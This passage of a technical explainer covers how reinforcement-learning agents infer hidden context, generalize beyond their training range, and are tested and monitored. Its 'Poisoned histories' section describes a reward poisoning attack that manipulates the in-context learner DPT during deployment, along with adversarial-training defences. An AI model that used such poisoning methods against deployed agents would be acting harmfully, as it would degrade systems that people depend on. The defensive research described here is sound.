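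The overestimate can be very large in long tasks. In the tiger problem, a standard test for planning under uncertainty, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other, and −1 for listening. After a door opens, the tiger's position is drawn again. *Convex Is Back* (2025) calculates that, with γ = 0.95, the exact value of acting optimally is −20 if listening reveals nothing and about 87 if it always reveals the tiger. The QMDP value is 189 in both cases, because the formula doesn't depend on how informative listening is.

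Acting as if the belief will never change is the opposite shortcut, and it also undervalues information. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) argues that many common reinforcement-learning algorithms in effect do this. On the invented floor, a robot that did this would expect to walk slowly even after a test. It would therefore value testing at −1 + 4 = 3 and choose to walk slowly at once, which it values at 4. The paper proposes adding a reward during training for gaining valuable information.

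### When the average is exact

The QMDP value is never below the true optimal value, so it can still be useful as an upper bound. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* also gives a tighter one, the fast informed bound, which partly accounts for the next observation. When the context is fixed and the agent can see everything else, however, the fast informed bound gives the same values as QMDP, because it still chooses the next action separately for each possible current context.

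The average is exact if the current decision is the last, as when the robot chooses a single gait for the whole crossing. It is also exact if the next observation always reveals the context, whatever the agent does.

Averaging the returns over the possible contexts gives the exact value if the agent can act optimally from the next step on without knowing the context any better than it does now. This must be true after every action the agent might consider, including ones the best policy would never take. The context can still change how much the agent earns. In the Resistance grid world, for example, the shortest route is best at any failure rate, so averaging the returns over the possible rates gives the correct value. Gu and colleagues prove a general version for codes that preserve everything the best policy needs.

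All this assumes that the belief is right. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) studies a QMDP agent that chooses which sensors to use. If the sensors keep the agent's uncertainty low enough where a wrong action would cause a large loss, its expected loss relative to having full information is bounded. But that expectation uses the agent's initial belief. If that belief is wrong, the agent can keep choosing sensors that don't correct it, and in the paper's example its loss is the largest possible.

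## Deploying in conditions unlike training

An agent can do well in every training context and still fail in deployment because conditions have changed. The mix of contexts may be different, as when a robot trained on equal numbers of wet and dry floors is deployed at a swimming pool, where most floors are wet. The contexts themselves may be new, such as a load heavier than any in the simulator. Or the contexts may be familiar, but the estimator learned from data that other policies collected and infers the wrong context from the data the agent collects itself.

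### When the mix of contexts changes

In the invented floor example, half of all floors were wet and the sensor was right 80% of the time. Suppose the robot moves to a building where 80% of floors are wet and the sensor is just as accurate. The plug-in policy still averages 8.8 on dry floors and −2.8 on wet ones, but because more floors are wet, its overall average drops from 3 to 0.2 × 8.8 + 0.8 × (−2.8) = −0.48. A context-blind policy that always walks slowly still earns 4.

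The sensor makes no more mistakes than before, but more of them are now the serious kind, where the robot mistakes a wet floor for a dry one. Measuring the sensor's accuracy would not reveal this change.

The table also includes two policies that act on a belief. Both use the version of the sensor that reports which readings are 95% accurate and which are 65%. One still uses a prior that half of all floors are wet, and the other uses the correct prior.

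| Wet floors | Plug-in | Always slow | Belief, old prior | Belief, correct prior | True context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.48 | 4 | 6.11 | 6.48 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 80% | −0.48 | 4 | 3.89 | 4 | 5.2 |

The old prior does little harm here. The robot walks fast only after a 95% "dry" reading, and in the wetter building such a floor is wet 17% of the time instead of 5%. That is just over the 15% limit for walking fast, so each of these decisions loses only about 1 point, and only 11.5% of all decisions are of this kind. The same change did much more harm with the 90% sensor from the earlier example, where it left the robot with 2.4 points instead of 4.

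The plug-in policy beats walking slowly when fewer than about 41% of floors are wet, and when 20% are wet, no policy using this sensor can do better. A designer who tests on only one mix of wet and dry floors could therefore find the policy better or worse than walking slowly, depending on the mix.

A designer who knows the new mix can correct a belief without retraining anything, by multiplying each context's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. After a 95% "dry" reading, this gives 0.05 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.08 for wet and 0.95 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.38 for dry, so the probability of a wet floor becomes 0.08 ÷ 0.46, or 17%. The policy can stay as it is, because the value of walking fast at a given probability doesn't depend on how common wet floors are. The correction works only if the belief was calibrated on the old mix and each type of floor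 still produces the same readings. A policy that receives the raw history can't be corrected this way, because the old frequencies are built into its weights.

More evidence also makes the old mix matter less. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, studied how quickly this happens in in-context learning, where a model with fixed weights reads a few worked examples and predicts the next answer. The hidden context is the type of function that produced the examples. They derived an upper limit on the extra error from not knowing the type. The part of the limit that depends on training frequency is proportional to:

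(1 − α)/α × e^(−Dk/2)

Here α is the share of training tasks of the true type, k is the number of examples, and D is the average evidence per example, in nats, against the wrong type that is hardest to rule out. If a type made up 1% of training instead of 50%, the first factor is 99 instead of 1. Offsetting this takes about 9.2/D more examples, which is about nine if D is 1 and 92 if D is 0.1. If the type never appeared in training, the limit is infinite.

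In the main experiment, which used two types of function, a small transformer often came close to a predictor that was given the type after seeing about three examples. The transformer received these examples regardless of what it predicted, but a robot that always walks slowly may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior.

### Racing unfamiliar cars

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) found that giving a policy the true context can be worse than giving it no context when the true context lies outside the training range.

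One experiment used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator with about 500 cars. An algorithm used features such as mass, length, weight distribution and type of drive to score how unusual each car was. The agents trained on the most ordinary 80% of the cars and then raced the remaining 20%.

SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control) has an encoder and an estimator like RMA's, but trains them at the same time instead of one after the other, so the encoder output that the estimator learns to predict keeps changing. The policy that uses the estimates chooses all the actions during training. It regularly copies its layers, apart from the estimator, from the expert policy, which receives the true context.

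The table shows the share of unseen cars with which each policy finished a lap, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Raw history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| Inferred context (RMA) | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Inferred context (SPARC) | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| True context | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

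The true-context policy completed Grand Valley and Catalunya with fewer of the unfamiliar cars than the policy that received no information about the car. With familiar cars, the true-context policy was the fastest on all three tracks and finished with at least 99% of the cars.

The comparison between SPARC and the true-context policy is confounded because only SPARC received history. History could help with things that the list of car features leaves out. But it can't explain why the context-blind policy did better than the true-context policy on two tracks, since neither received history and they differed only in the context inputs. Those results are good evidence that the true context itself did harm there. Measuring how much SPARC gains from estimating the context would require another policy that receives both the true context and the history.

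On the Nürburgring, by contrast, the true context helped, but RMA got fewer cars to the finish than the context-blind policy did. RMA also did worse on familiar cars (88.0% against 95.9%), so unfamiliar cars can't be the whole reason. Grooten and colleagues suspect the handover between RMA's two phases, because the designer has to pick one saved version of the expert and the estimator may fit that version's quirks.

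SPARC's advantage was in finishing laps rather than in speed. Grooten and colleagues measured each lap time as a multiple of the time of the game's built-in driver, and counted an unfinished lap as 2. SPARC had the best average for unseen cars on Grand Valley, at 1.049 against 1.064 for the context-blind policy. Without the unfinished laps, the averages are about 1.03 for SPARC and 1.02 for the context-blind policy, though SPARC's includes a few difficult cars that the other policy couldn't get round the track. SPARC completed laps with only about three more cars in every hundred.

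Another test used simulated robots in wind, with test winds drawn from a range twice as wide as in training. The table shows average returns for winds outside the training range.

| Policy | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 5,725 | 1,274 | 2,496 |
| Raw history | 8,760 | 1,367 | 1,535 |
| Inferred context (RMA) | 9,034 | 1,308 | 2,306 |
| Inferred context (SPARC) | 10,018 | 1,348 | 2,528 |
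| True context | 7,821 | 1,710 | 2,325 |

The policy given the true context was clearly best on the hopper, a one-legged robot, so a true context can be useful even when it is unfamiliar. On the half-cheetah, all three policies with history beat it, though its results varied a lot between training runs. On the walker, the policy given raw history did badly, and the others were too close to rank.

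### Why a correct input can mislead a policy

A network learns how to respond to an input only from the values and combinations in its training data. Suppose every heavy car in training is also long, and heavy cars need to brake early. The network could link early braking to mass, length or a blend of the two and fit the training cars equally well. If it relies on length, it will brake too late in a car that is heavy but short, even if it is given the exact mass. Grooten and colleagues selected for such combinations by holding out the most unusual cars.

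Values beyond the training range cause a similar problem. Suppose the right setting for some control is c², and c ranged from 0 to 1 in training. A ReLU network approximates the curve with straight pieces, and the last piece has a slope of about 2. Beyond the training range the network may continue along that line, so at c = 3 it gives about 5 instead of 9. Inputs that barely varied in training are a worse problem, because the training data contain almost no information about how to respond when they change. In Beukman and colleagues' pole-balancing test, changing irrelevant inputs from 1 to 0 ruined a policy that received the context by concatenation.

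An estimator infers a car's code from how the car moves, not from a list of its features. If an unfamiliar car skids much like a familiar one, the estimator may output the familiar car's code. That code misdescribes the car, but the policy has learned to drive with it. The same explanation fits Yu and colleagues' finding that estimated parameters worked better than true ones outside the training range. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly. One way to test it would be to measure whether the codes for unseen cars stay close to those from training.

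A simpler racing test gives some support to the explanation. Grooten and colleagues took one car and varied only its engine power and mass, between 75% and 125% of normal in training and between 50% and 150% in testing. Training covered every combination within its range, so the network could separate the effects of power and mass. The policy given the true context finished a lap in 99.3% of the settings outside the training range, compared with 99.9% for SPARC and 98.8% for the context-blind policy. However, the task may have been easier because it involved only one car and two inputs.

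The true context can also omit whatever has changed. After the agents had trained, a game update changed the physics. The true-context policy's inputs described the car but not the new physics. On Grand Valley, it failed with around 10% of unseen cars, while SPARC still finished with more than 95%. But the true-context policy had already failed with 9% of those cars before the update, so the update seems to have caused few additional failures.

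### Preparing the policy for unfamiliar codes

Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a good estimator may give a new task a new code that the policy has never trained on. Improving the estimator further doesn't help, because the weakness is in the policy.

Their method, PLATO, invents unfamiliar codes during training. It takes the code z of a training task and pushes it away from the centre of all the codes in the batch:

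new z = z + α × σ × (d/d̄)² × (direction away from the centre)

Here d is the code's distance from the centre, d̄ is the average distance, σ is the spread of the distances, and α sets the overall size of the push. A code at twice the average distance moves four times as far as one at the average distance. Codes near the edge of the training range therefore get the largest pushes, which can carry them outside the range, while codes near the centre move much less.

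Several learned models then predict transitions in a task with the new code, and the policy trains on both these imagined transitions and real ones. The models are unreliable for codes they haven't trained on, so each imagined transition has weight 1/(1 + λu), where u measures how much the models disagree and λ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the weight. The value function trains only on real data, because errors in imagined data would build up in its estimates.

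PLATO had the highest average return outside the training range on all eight simulated robot tasks, though its lead was small on four of them. PLATO builds on an earlier method, CSRO, so comparing the two shows what the extra training adds.

| Task | CSRO, inside range | CSRO, outside | PLATO, inside range | PLATO, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, running direction | 547 | −17 | 617 | 139 |
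| Walker, friction | 386 | 361 | 682 | 649 |

On the walker, PLATO gained almost as much outside the training range as inside it, which suggests that its policy is better overall rather than better at coping with new contexts. The running-direction task is stronger evidence that PLATO copes better with new contexts, because it gained 156 outside the range and only 70 inside. It still lost more than three quarters of its return when the direction was new.

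The disagreement between the models could also serve as a warning in deployment. On a task with varying friction, it was 13 times higher outside the training range than inside. On the running-direction task, it had a rank correlation of 0.55 with how hard each direction was for an agent without PLATO's extra training, while a code's distance from the centre had a correlation of about zero. Disagreement is therefore a better signal than distance for deciding when to switch to a cautious policy.

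### When other policies collected the data

In offline meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions for each task. It then has to infer a new task from a few transitions and act on that inference. The recordings for each task usually come from a different policy, one that had learned to do that task.

Suppose the tasks differ in the direction a robot should run. In the recordings for "north", the robot mostly runs north, so an estimator can tell the tasks apart from where the robot goes, without using the rewards. An estimator that does this has learned to recognise which policy collected the data, a shortcut that works perfectly on the recordings.

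In deployment, the agent collects its own data and doesn't know the task at first. If it happens to set off east when the task is to go north, the estimator outputs "east". The policy then keeps running east, which makes the new data look even more like the recordings for "east". The low rewards should reveal the mistake, but the estimator never learned to use them. This is a form of the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

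This mismatch is called context distribution shift, for which Nakhaei and colleagues cite Pong, Nair and colleagues (2022). *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside MDP ambiguity, a problem it credits to Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021). MDP ambiguity means that the recordings don't contain enough evidence to identify the task. If the "north" recordings never show the robot running east, they can't show that running east earns nothing in that task. A single task that rewards both directions would fit all the data equally well. A better estimator can't fix this, because it can't supply the missing transitions.

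The information in a code z about the recorded transitions splits into two parts:

I(z; s, a, r, s′) = I(z; r, s′ | s, a) + I(z; s, a)

The first part describes how the world responds to an action in a given state, which depends on the task. The second describes which states and actions appear, which depends heavily on the policy that made the recordings. Ideally, the code would keep only the first part.

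CSRO penalises the second part directly, but a strict penalty would also discard real evidence about the context, such as the agent's position in the windy grid world.

MetaSTAR, by Qian and colleagues, trains a transformer to predict how a compressed version of the state and reward will change, given the earlier states and actions. It takes the task code from the same network, because predicting these changes well requires information about how the world responds to actions. A contrastive loss also pulls together codes from different segments of data on the same task.

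The table gives each method's return in two tests, first with recorded data from the test task and then with data that the agent collected itself. FOCAL uses only a contrastive loss, and UNICORN adds prediction of the next state and reward.

| What varies | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running direction | 194 → 115 | 141 → 109 | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
| Running speed | −36 → −57 | −38 → −57 | −32 → −56 | −33 → −60 |
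| Running speed, sparse rewards | 242 → 196 | 169 → 137 | 238 → 212 | 296 → 260 |
| Goal location, sparse rewards | 28 → 5 | 13 → 4 | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |
| Hopper's physical parameters | 253 → 245 | 236 → 242 | 296 → 289 | 276 → 279 |

On the running-direction task, FOCAL lost 41% of its return when it had to use data it had collected itself, and MetaSTAR lost 3%. CSRO lost less than FOCAL but started lower, so the two finished about level. MetaSTAR was no better than the others at running at a hidden speed with ordinary rewards. On the hopper, the source of the data hardly mattered for any method. This is probably because a hopper's weight affects every jump, whichever policy controls it, whereas a robot has to try the right direction to find out that it is rewarded.

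Qian and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee that if the prediction loss is at most ε, data from two different policies on the same task should produce similar codes, with a total-variation distance below √(2ε). But their training stops lowering the loss once it reaches 1, which makes the bound about 1.41. Total-variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that loss, and the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

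Learning to ignore which policy collected the data doesn't prepare an agent for new contexts. In a separate test, MetaSTAR averaged 269 on running directions inside the training range and 59 on directions outside it.

The source of the test data also affects how far a published result applies. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual bell-curve belief about the task with one that can have several peaks, and makes the value function more cautious about unfamiliar actions. Its agent succeeded in 86% of attempts on average across eight robot-arm tasks, compared with 80% for FOCAL. However, both agents inferred the task from recorded data, so the result doesn't show how well either would infer it from its own first attempts.

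Nakhaei and colleagues used the more realistic test, in which the agent starts with a code of zero and updates it at every step from its own transitions. They also measured the three sources of error in their extended simulation lemma, and the error from inferring the task was the largest in most experiments. They measured these errors on the training transitions, so the results don't include any extra error caused by data the agent collects itself.

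If a simulator is available, the simplest remedy is to let the agent act on its own estimates while the estimator is being trained, as RMA does. If only recordings are available, a designer should at least compare the returns from recorded and self-collected data before relying on the estimator.

### Unavoidable ambiguity and error from the shift

A drop in returns after conditions change doesn't prove that the agent has failed to adapt. The new conditions may simply provide less evidence. Wakayama and Suzuki's theory separates the two effects for a model that predicts from examples:

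expected squared error = posterior variance + Bayes gap

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal learner with the same examples, and it corresponds to the unavoidable ambiguity in an agent's return. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the ideal learner's, and it corresponds to the avoidable error in that return.

In an invented task, a learner sees four examples of y = w × x + noise and has to predict w × x for a new x of the same size. Both w and the noise follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal estimate of w is the sum of x × y, divided by 1 plus the sum of x². If x is always 1 or −1 in training, the divisor is always 5. A learner could memorise the 5 and still make ideal estimates in training, but they would no longer be ideal if the size of x changed, because the correct divisor would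 change too.

| Size of x in deployment | Posterior variance | Bayes gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 21.7 |

The problem has become only slightly harder for an ideal learner, but the memorised divisor makes this learner's predictions useless.

Wakayama and Suzuki proved a limit on how much the Bayes gap can change when the inputs shift. In the simplest case it is:

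change in Bayes gap ≤ 2 × (B₁ + B₂) × (L₁ + L₂) × W

B₁ and B₂ are the largest outputs of the model and of the true function. L₁ and L₂ measure how sharply the model's predictions and the ideal ones can change with their inputs. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the training prompts must be moved to match the deployment prompts, averaged over prompt lengths. The limit therefore grows in proportion to the shift and is lower for a model with smoother responses. The theorem doesn't cover the invented example because its outputs have no cap.

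The theorem assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same and that the inputs don't depend on the model's predictions. But an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so one wrong estimate can enlarge the shift, as with the robot that ran east. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a deployed policy, though the split is still useful for interpreting results.

In MetaSTAR's goal-location task, the return fell from 42 when the agent inferred the goal from recorded data to 21 when it used data it had collected itself. The agent earns a reward only near the goal, so it has to search before its own data can show where the goal is. Recordings from a policy that had already learned to reach the goal can show this from the start. Some of the fall is therefore unavoidable, even with a perfect estimator. To find out how much, one would need the return of an agent that searches the candidate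 goals as efficiently as possible.

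## Testing a context-conditioned agent

An agent can earn a good average return while ignoring its context estimate or relying on it so heavily that a slightly worse estimate would ruin its performance. Seven tests, run in order, can distinguish these cases. Most need a simulator, where the tester can set the true context and overwrite the estimate.

### Four policies with equal training

Test 1 compares a true-context policy, an inferred-context policy trained on estimates, a plug-in policy and a context-blind policy. All four need the same learning algorithm, network size and amount of training. The gap between the true-context and context-blind policies measures how much knowing the context improves performance. To measure the benefit of training on estimates that can be wrong, the test compares the inferred-context policy with the plug-in policy. The clearest bad result is a plug-in policy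 that scores below the context-blind one, because the agent would then do better without the estimator.

If all four score about the same, the comparison can't show whether the estimator is good. Ndir and colleagues found a context-blind policy competitive on CartPole, so a high score there is weak evidence of good inference. The task may also leave little room for better prediction, as Smirnov and colleagues warn.

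Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning*, trained three controllers for a four-legged robot, varying only the context input. On simulated stairs in familiar conditions, the controller without context succeeded in 1,580 of 2,000 trials. The controller with one inferred context code succeeded in 1,905, and the one with separate codes for the terrain and the robot succeeded in 1,892. The codes helped, but the comparison didn't include a controller given the true context, so it's unclear how many of the remaining failures a better estimate would prevent.

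### Tampering with the estimate

Test 2 replaces the estimate with the true context plus an error of known size, and plots the return against the error. This measures how errors affect the policy separately from how often the estimator makes them. The plot should also show the context-blind policy's return as a horizontal line, because an estimate is only worth using while the curve stays above that line. On the invented floor, a plug-in policy whose sensor is wrong at rate e averages 7 − 20e points, which falls below the 4 points for always walking slowly once e passes 15%. The result is bad if the real estimator's error is above the crossing point or just below it.

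In Beukman and colleagues' tests with noisy contexts, the context-blind policy provided a constant baseline, since noise in the context can't affect a policy that doesn't use it. Adding noise during training made the policy with concatenated inputs more robust but made the adapter worse, so training with noise isn't a reliable fix.

Random noise is also an easy test, because errors that change direction at every step can partly cancel out. A real estimator may be wrong in the same direction for a whole episode, so the tester should also inject constant errors, in each direction separately. Test 2 shows what happens to a trained agent when its sensor deteriorates. Karine and colleagues' health-app results don't show this, because they trained new agents at each error rate.

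Test 3 gives the policy an estimate from an episode with a different context, so the estimate is realistic but doesn't match the current episode. If the return doesn't change in a task where the context matters, the policy isn't using the estimate. Any lead it had over the context-blind policy must have come from something else, such as a larger network.

*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) applied this test to a robot policy that receives 20 demonstrations of its task as context. When the demonstrations were of a different task, success fell from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight held-out tasks, and from 87.9% to 1.7% on 12 tasks where the policy was much stronger. The policy clearly uses the demonstrations and has no effective fallback when they are wrong.

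A large drop in score is a warning if the agent ends up performing worse than a context-blind one. Kim and colleagues tested controllers on a real robot climbing stairs with a load and weakened joint control. They gave the single-code controller a code from either simulated stairs or real flat ground. Each code matched only part of the situation, and the controller failed all five attempts with each. The context-blind controller succeeded in two of five attempts, and the controller with separate terrain and robot codes, one from each source, succeeded in four. Five attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but a partly wrong code seems to have been worse than none.

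Test 4 freezes the estimate partway through an episode to measure how much updating it helps. Freezing A-RMA's estimate at the first step halved the time before the robot fell. Repeating the test with later and later freezes shows how long the agent needs to identify its context. If freezing at the first step makes no difference, either one observation is enough or the estimator isn't using later evidence. If freezing improves the return, the estimate is probably drifting away from the true context. This test has to come after the swap, because freezing also makes no difference to a policy that ignores its estimate.

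### Wider ranges and sudden changes

Test 5 moves the context beyond the training range in steps. A policy does badly if it starts performing worse than the context-blind policy before the context reaches conditions it is likely to meet. Kim and colleagues ran this test on simulated stairs with increasing loads and scored each controller on how long it lasted. The best scores were close to 1.

| Controller | 0 kg | 3 kg | 6 kg | 9 kg |
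|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.897 |
| One inferred code | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.942 | 0.745 |
| Separate codes | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.953 |

The 6 and 9 kilogram loads were outside the training range. A test that stopped at 3 kilograms would have found almost no difference between the controllers, but at 9 kilograms the single code clearly hurt performance. Ndir and colleagues report results for contexts between the training values separately from results for those beyond them. This is good practice because a combined average can hide such a drop. Tests should also include unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, like the unusual cars in SPARC's racing tests.

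Test 6 changes the context mid-episode and measures how long the agent takes to recover. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* points out that some delay is unavoidable. If the estimator reads the last fifty steps, a recovery of about fifty steps is normal. A much longer recovery suggests that the agent's own mistakes are distorting the context estimate.

The tester should change the context at random times and in both directions, since walking from a dry patch onto a wet one is far more harmful than the reverse. The tester should record both when the context estimate recovers and when the return does, because a corrected estimate doesn't help a robot that has already fallen.

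An agent can also mistake small fluctuations for new contexts. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) tested for this by adding noise to the context between switches. Its method performed about equally well at all four noise levels, from 0.01 to 0.2, on a task where a four-legged robot had to run in a changing direction.

### Poisoned histories

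Test 7 corrupts the history that the agent learns from, either randomly, to imitate a faulty sensor, or deliberately, to imitate an attacker who picks the most harmful changes. An agent that passes with random corruption can still fail when the corruption is deliberate.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studied attacks on DPT, a transformer trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards. DPT's weights stay fixed in deployment, so it adapts to a new task only through that history.

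The attacker sees each true reward and, on a random 10%, 20% or 40% of steps, can replace the reward that the agent sees. The attacker tries to make the agent earn as little true reward as possible, and is penalised for changes beyond a set budget. The agent doesn't know which rewards are false or whether an attacker is present. The attack happens only in deployment.

In the main experiment, the agent chose among five options for 500 rounds. The options' average rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the attacker could corrupt 40% of rounds. The table shows regret, the total true reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

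| Agent | No attack | Attacker trained against DPT | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 97.7 | 34.2 |
| crUCB, a method designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 85.0 | 31.8 |

The attack increased DPT's regret fivefold. Adversarial training, which trains DPT and a population of attackers at the same time, recovered about 72% of the lost performance. It also worked against attackers trained on other algorithms, with regret between 23.8 and 29.8, but gave no benefit against random corruption.

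The budget was large enough for the attacker to lower the best option's reward by about 3 whenever it intervened. Intervening at 40% of steps therefore lowers the observed average by 1.2. That is more than the range of true averages, so an agent that only averages its rewards will prefer the wrong option. An agent that has learned to recognise tampering can still use the 60% of rewards that are genuine.

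The protection depended on the type of attacker, and was much weaker against an adaptive one, which chooses its changes by looking at the agent's past actions and rewards. Against this attacker, DPT trained against simpler attackers had a regret of 88.1, not clearly better than ordinary DPT's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret under attack to 37.1, but raised the regret without an attack to 21.3.

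The same pattern appeared in a grid world with two hidden goals. The attack cut DPT's reward from 307 to 144, and adversarial training restored it to 268. Without an attack, however, the adversarially trained agent earned only 267. The method also needs the correct action for every training task, which designers often don't have. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the correct actions in the five-option task with the second-best option, regret under attack rose from about 24 to 41.

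### Where the errors fall

Estimator accuracy is easy to measure, but it can't replace these tests because the agent's performance also depends on which contexts the estimator gets wrong. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the plug-in policy averages 5.8 if all the mistakes are on dry floors and 0.2 if they are all on wet ones, compared with 4 for always walking slowly.

Errors also do more harm when they end the episode. In Karine and colleagues' simulation, giving the agent probabilities instead of best guesses tended to help most when wrong messages were most likely to make the user abandon the app. In other tasks, one error leads to the next. Gu and colleagues found that an agent with a single-guess estimator drifted into states outside the estimator's training data, where the estimator's errors compounded and the agent's performance collapsed. Measuring the estimator's accuracy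 on ordinary training data would not reveal this problem.

The results of every test should therefore include the overall mean, the average in the worst context and the average over the worst few per cent of episodes. The same applies to internal measurements, such as an agent's confidence in its context estimate. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tracked this confidence in a robot. In unfamiliar conditions, the average confidence stayed moderate while the average over the lowest quarter of values was low, because the estimate was unreliable only at certain moments.

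If the estimator reports probabilities, the tester should also group its estimates by reported probability and check whether the share that were right in each group matches that probability. The tester should repeat this calibration check for each context, because an estimator can be overconfident on wet floors and underconfident on dry ones but still look calibrated overall.

### Alarms during operation

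No set of tests covers every condition, so a deployed agent also needs a way to detect when its context estimate has stopped working. One way is to predict each next state from the current state, the action and the estimated context, then compare the prediction with what happens. A persistent mismatch means the estimate is wrong or the conditions are new.

Suppose a robot's controller is set for a dry floor, where a foot slips on 5% of steps, but the floor is wet and a foot slips on 60%. An alarm that sounds at the first slip detects the wet floor after 1.7 steps on average, but on a dry floor it gives a false alarm every 20 steps on average. Requiring two slips in a row increases the average delay to 4.4 steps and reduces false alarms to one every 420 steps. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) proposed measuring both detection delay and false alarms, using faults that begin at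 random times.

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 alarms in six simulated environments, with ten trained policies in each. A third of the way through an episode, they introduced sensor noise, sensor dropouts, a sudden shift in the readings or a stuck actuator. They set the thresholds so that about 5% of steps in fault-free runs gave a false alarm. The table shows the average detection delay at that setting, and the share of fault-free steps that would give a false alarm if the threshold were set to catch 95% of faulty steps.

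| Alarm based on | Delay in steps | False alarms when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward predictions (ACTI) | 11.1 | 12.8% |
| One network's prediction error | 11.8 | 24.0% |
| Prediction errors from an ensemble (PEDM) | 12.5 | 22.0% |
| Statistics of recent readings | 38.9 | 22.1% |
| A running total of deviations (CUSUM) | 182.5 | 50.5% |

ACTI predicts the next state from the previous one and the previous state from the next, and compares how well the two predictions fit. The backward prediction turned out to be unnecessary. A version without it separated faulty from normal steps about as well and sounded two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Its score is:

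score = average over the last 20 steps of | surprise − usual surprise | ÷ usual spread

Surprise is the negative log-probability the model gives to the observed next state. Its usual values come from fault-free runs at the same point in the episode. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using only the latest step made ACTI more accurate, but increased the delay for medium-severity faults from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

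The delays in the table make the detectors look faster than they are. An alarm that sounded at random on 5% of steps would also sound within about 20 steps of a fault, on average. False alarms from real detectors tend to come in runs, which makes a lucky early one less likely, but some of the 11-step detections are probably coincidences. The study also didn't test whether an alarm came early enough to prevent a failure.

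The choice of alarm threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. In an earlier study of a simulated moon lander, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (*OOD-RL-Bench*, 2026) found that PEDM was the best of eight detectors at ranking faulty steps above normal ones. Yet it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen in fault-free validation data, so it raised few false alarms but often detected faults too late to be useful.

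A fair test also has to compare steps at the same point in an episode, because some scores rise as an episode goes on even when nothing is wrong. In the moon lander study, one detector seemed to separate "before" from "after" quite well even in runs with no fault. Both studies therefore compared each faulty run with a fault-free run that started from the same random seed.

Some changes are hard for any of these alarms to detect. Delayed sensor readings look plausible because they were correct a moment earlier. On the moon lander, ACTI ranked a delayed reading above a normal one only about 68% of the time (chance is 50%). An alarm based on transitions also misses false rewards, so it would not protect against reward poisoning.

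### Falling back safely

When an alarm sounds, the agent can switch to a context-blind or cautious policy. GRAM, a method for a four-legged robot, makes the change gradually within a single policy. During training, the policy sometimes receives a special code of all zeros while an adversary pushes the robot, so it learns to walk cautiously whenever it gets that code. In deployment, the estimator makes eight estimates from the same history, each with a different random input. The policy receives:

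code = α × average estimate + (1 − α) × cautious code

The weight α is 1 when the estimates agree and approaches 0 as they spread apart. Queeney and colleagues set α so that the 10% most uncertain moments in familiar conditions shift the code towards caution, and the 1% most uncertain shift it almost all the way. The table shows simulated returns, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
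|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred context | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Always cautious | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM's training without the fallback | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Switching between two separate policies | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

GRAM lost little performance in familiar conditions and nearly matched the cautious policy in very unfamiliar ones. Most of the improvement in very unfamiliar conditions came from GRAM's training, which raised the score from 0.42 to 0.55 without the fallback. The fallback added only 0.03.

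Switching between separately trained policies did no better than conditioning on the inferred context alone. The switch may have come too late, or the cautious policy may have taken over in positions it had never trained in. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that a designer has to test the alarm that triggers the switch together with the cautious policy.

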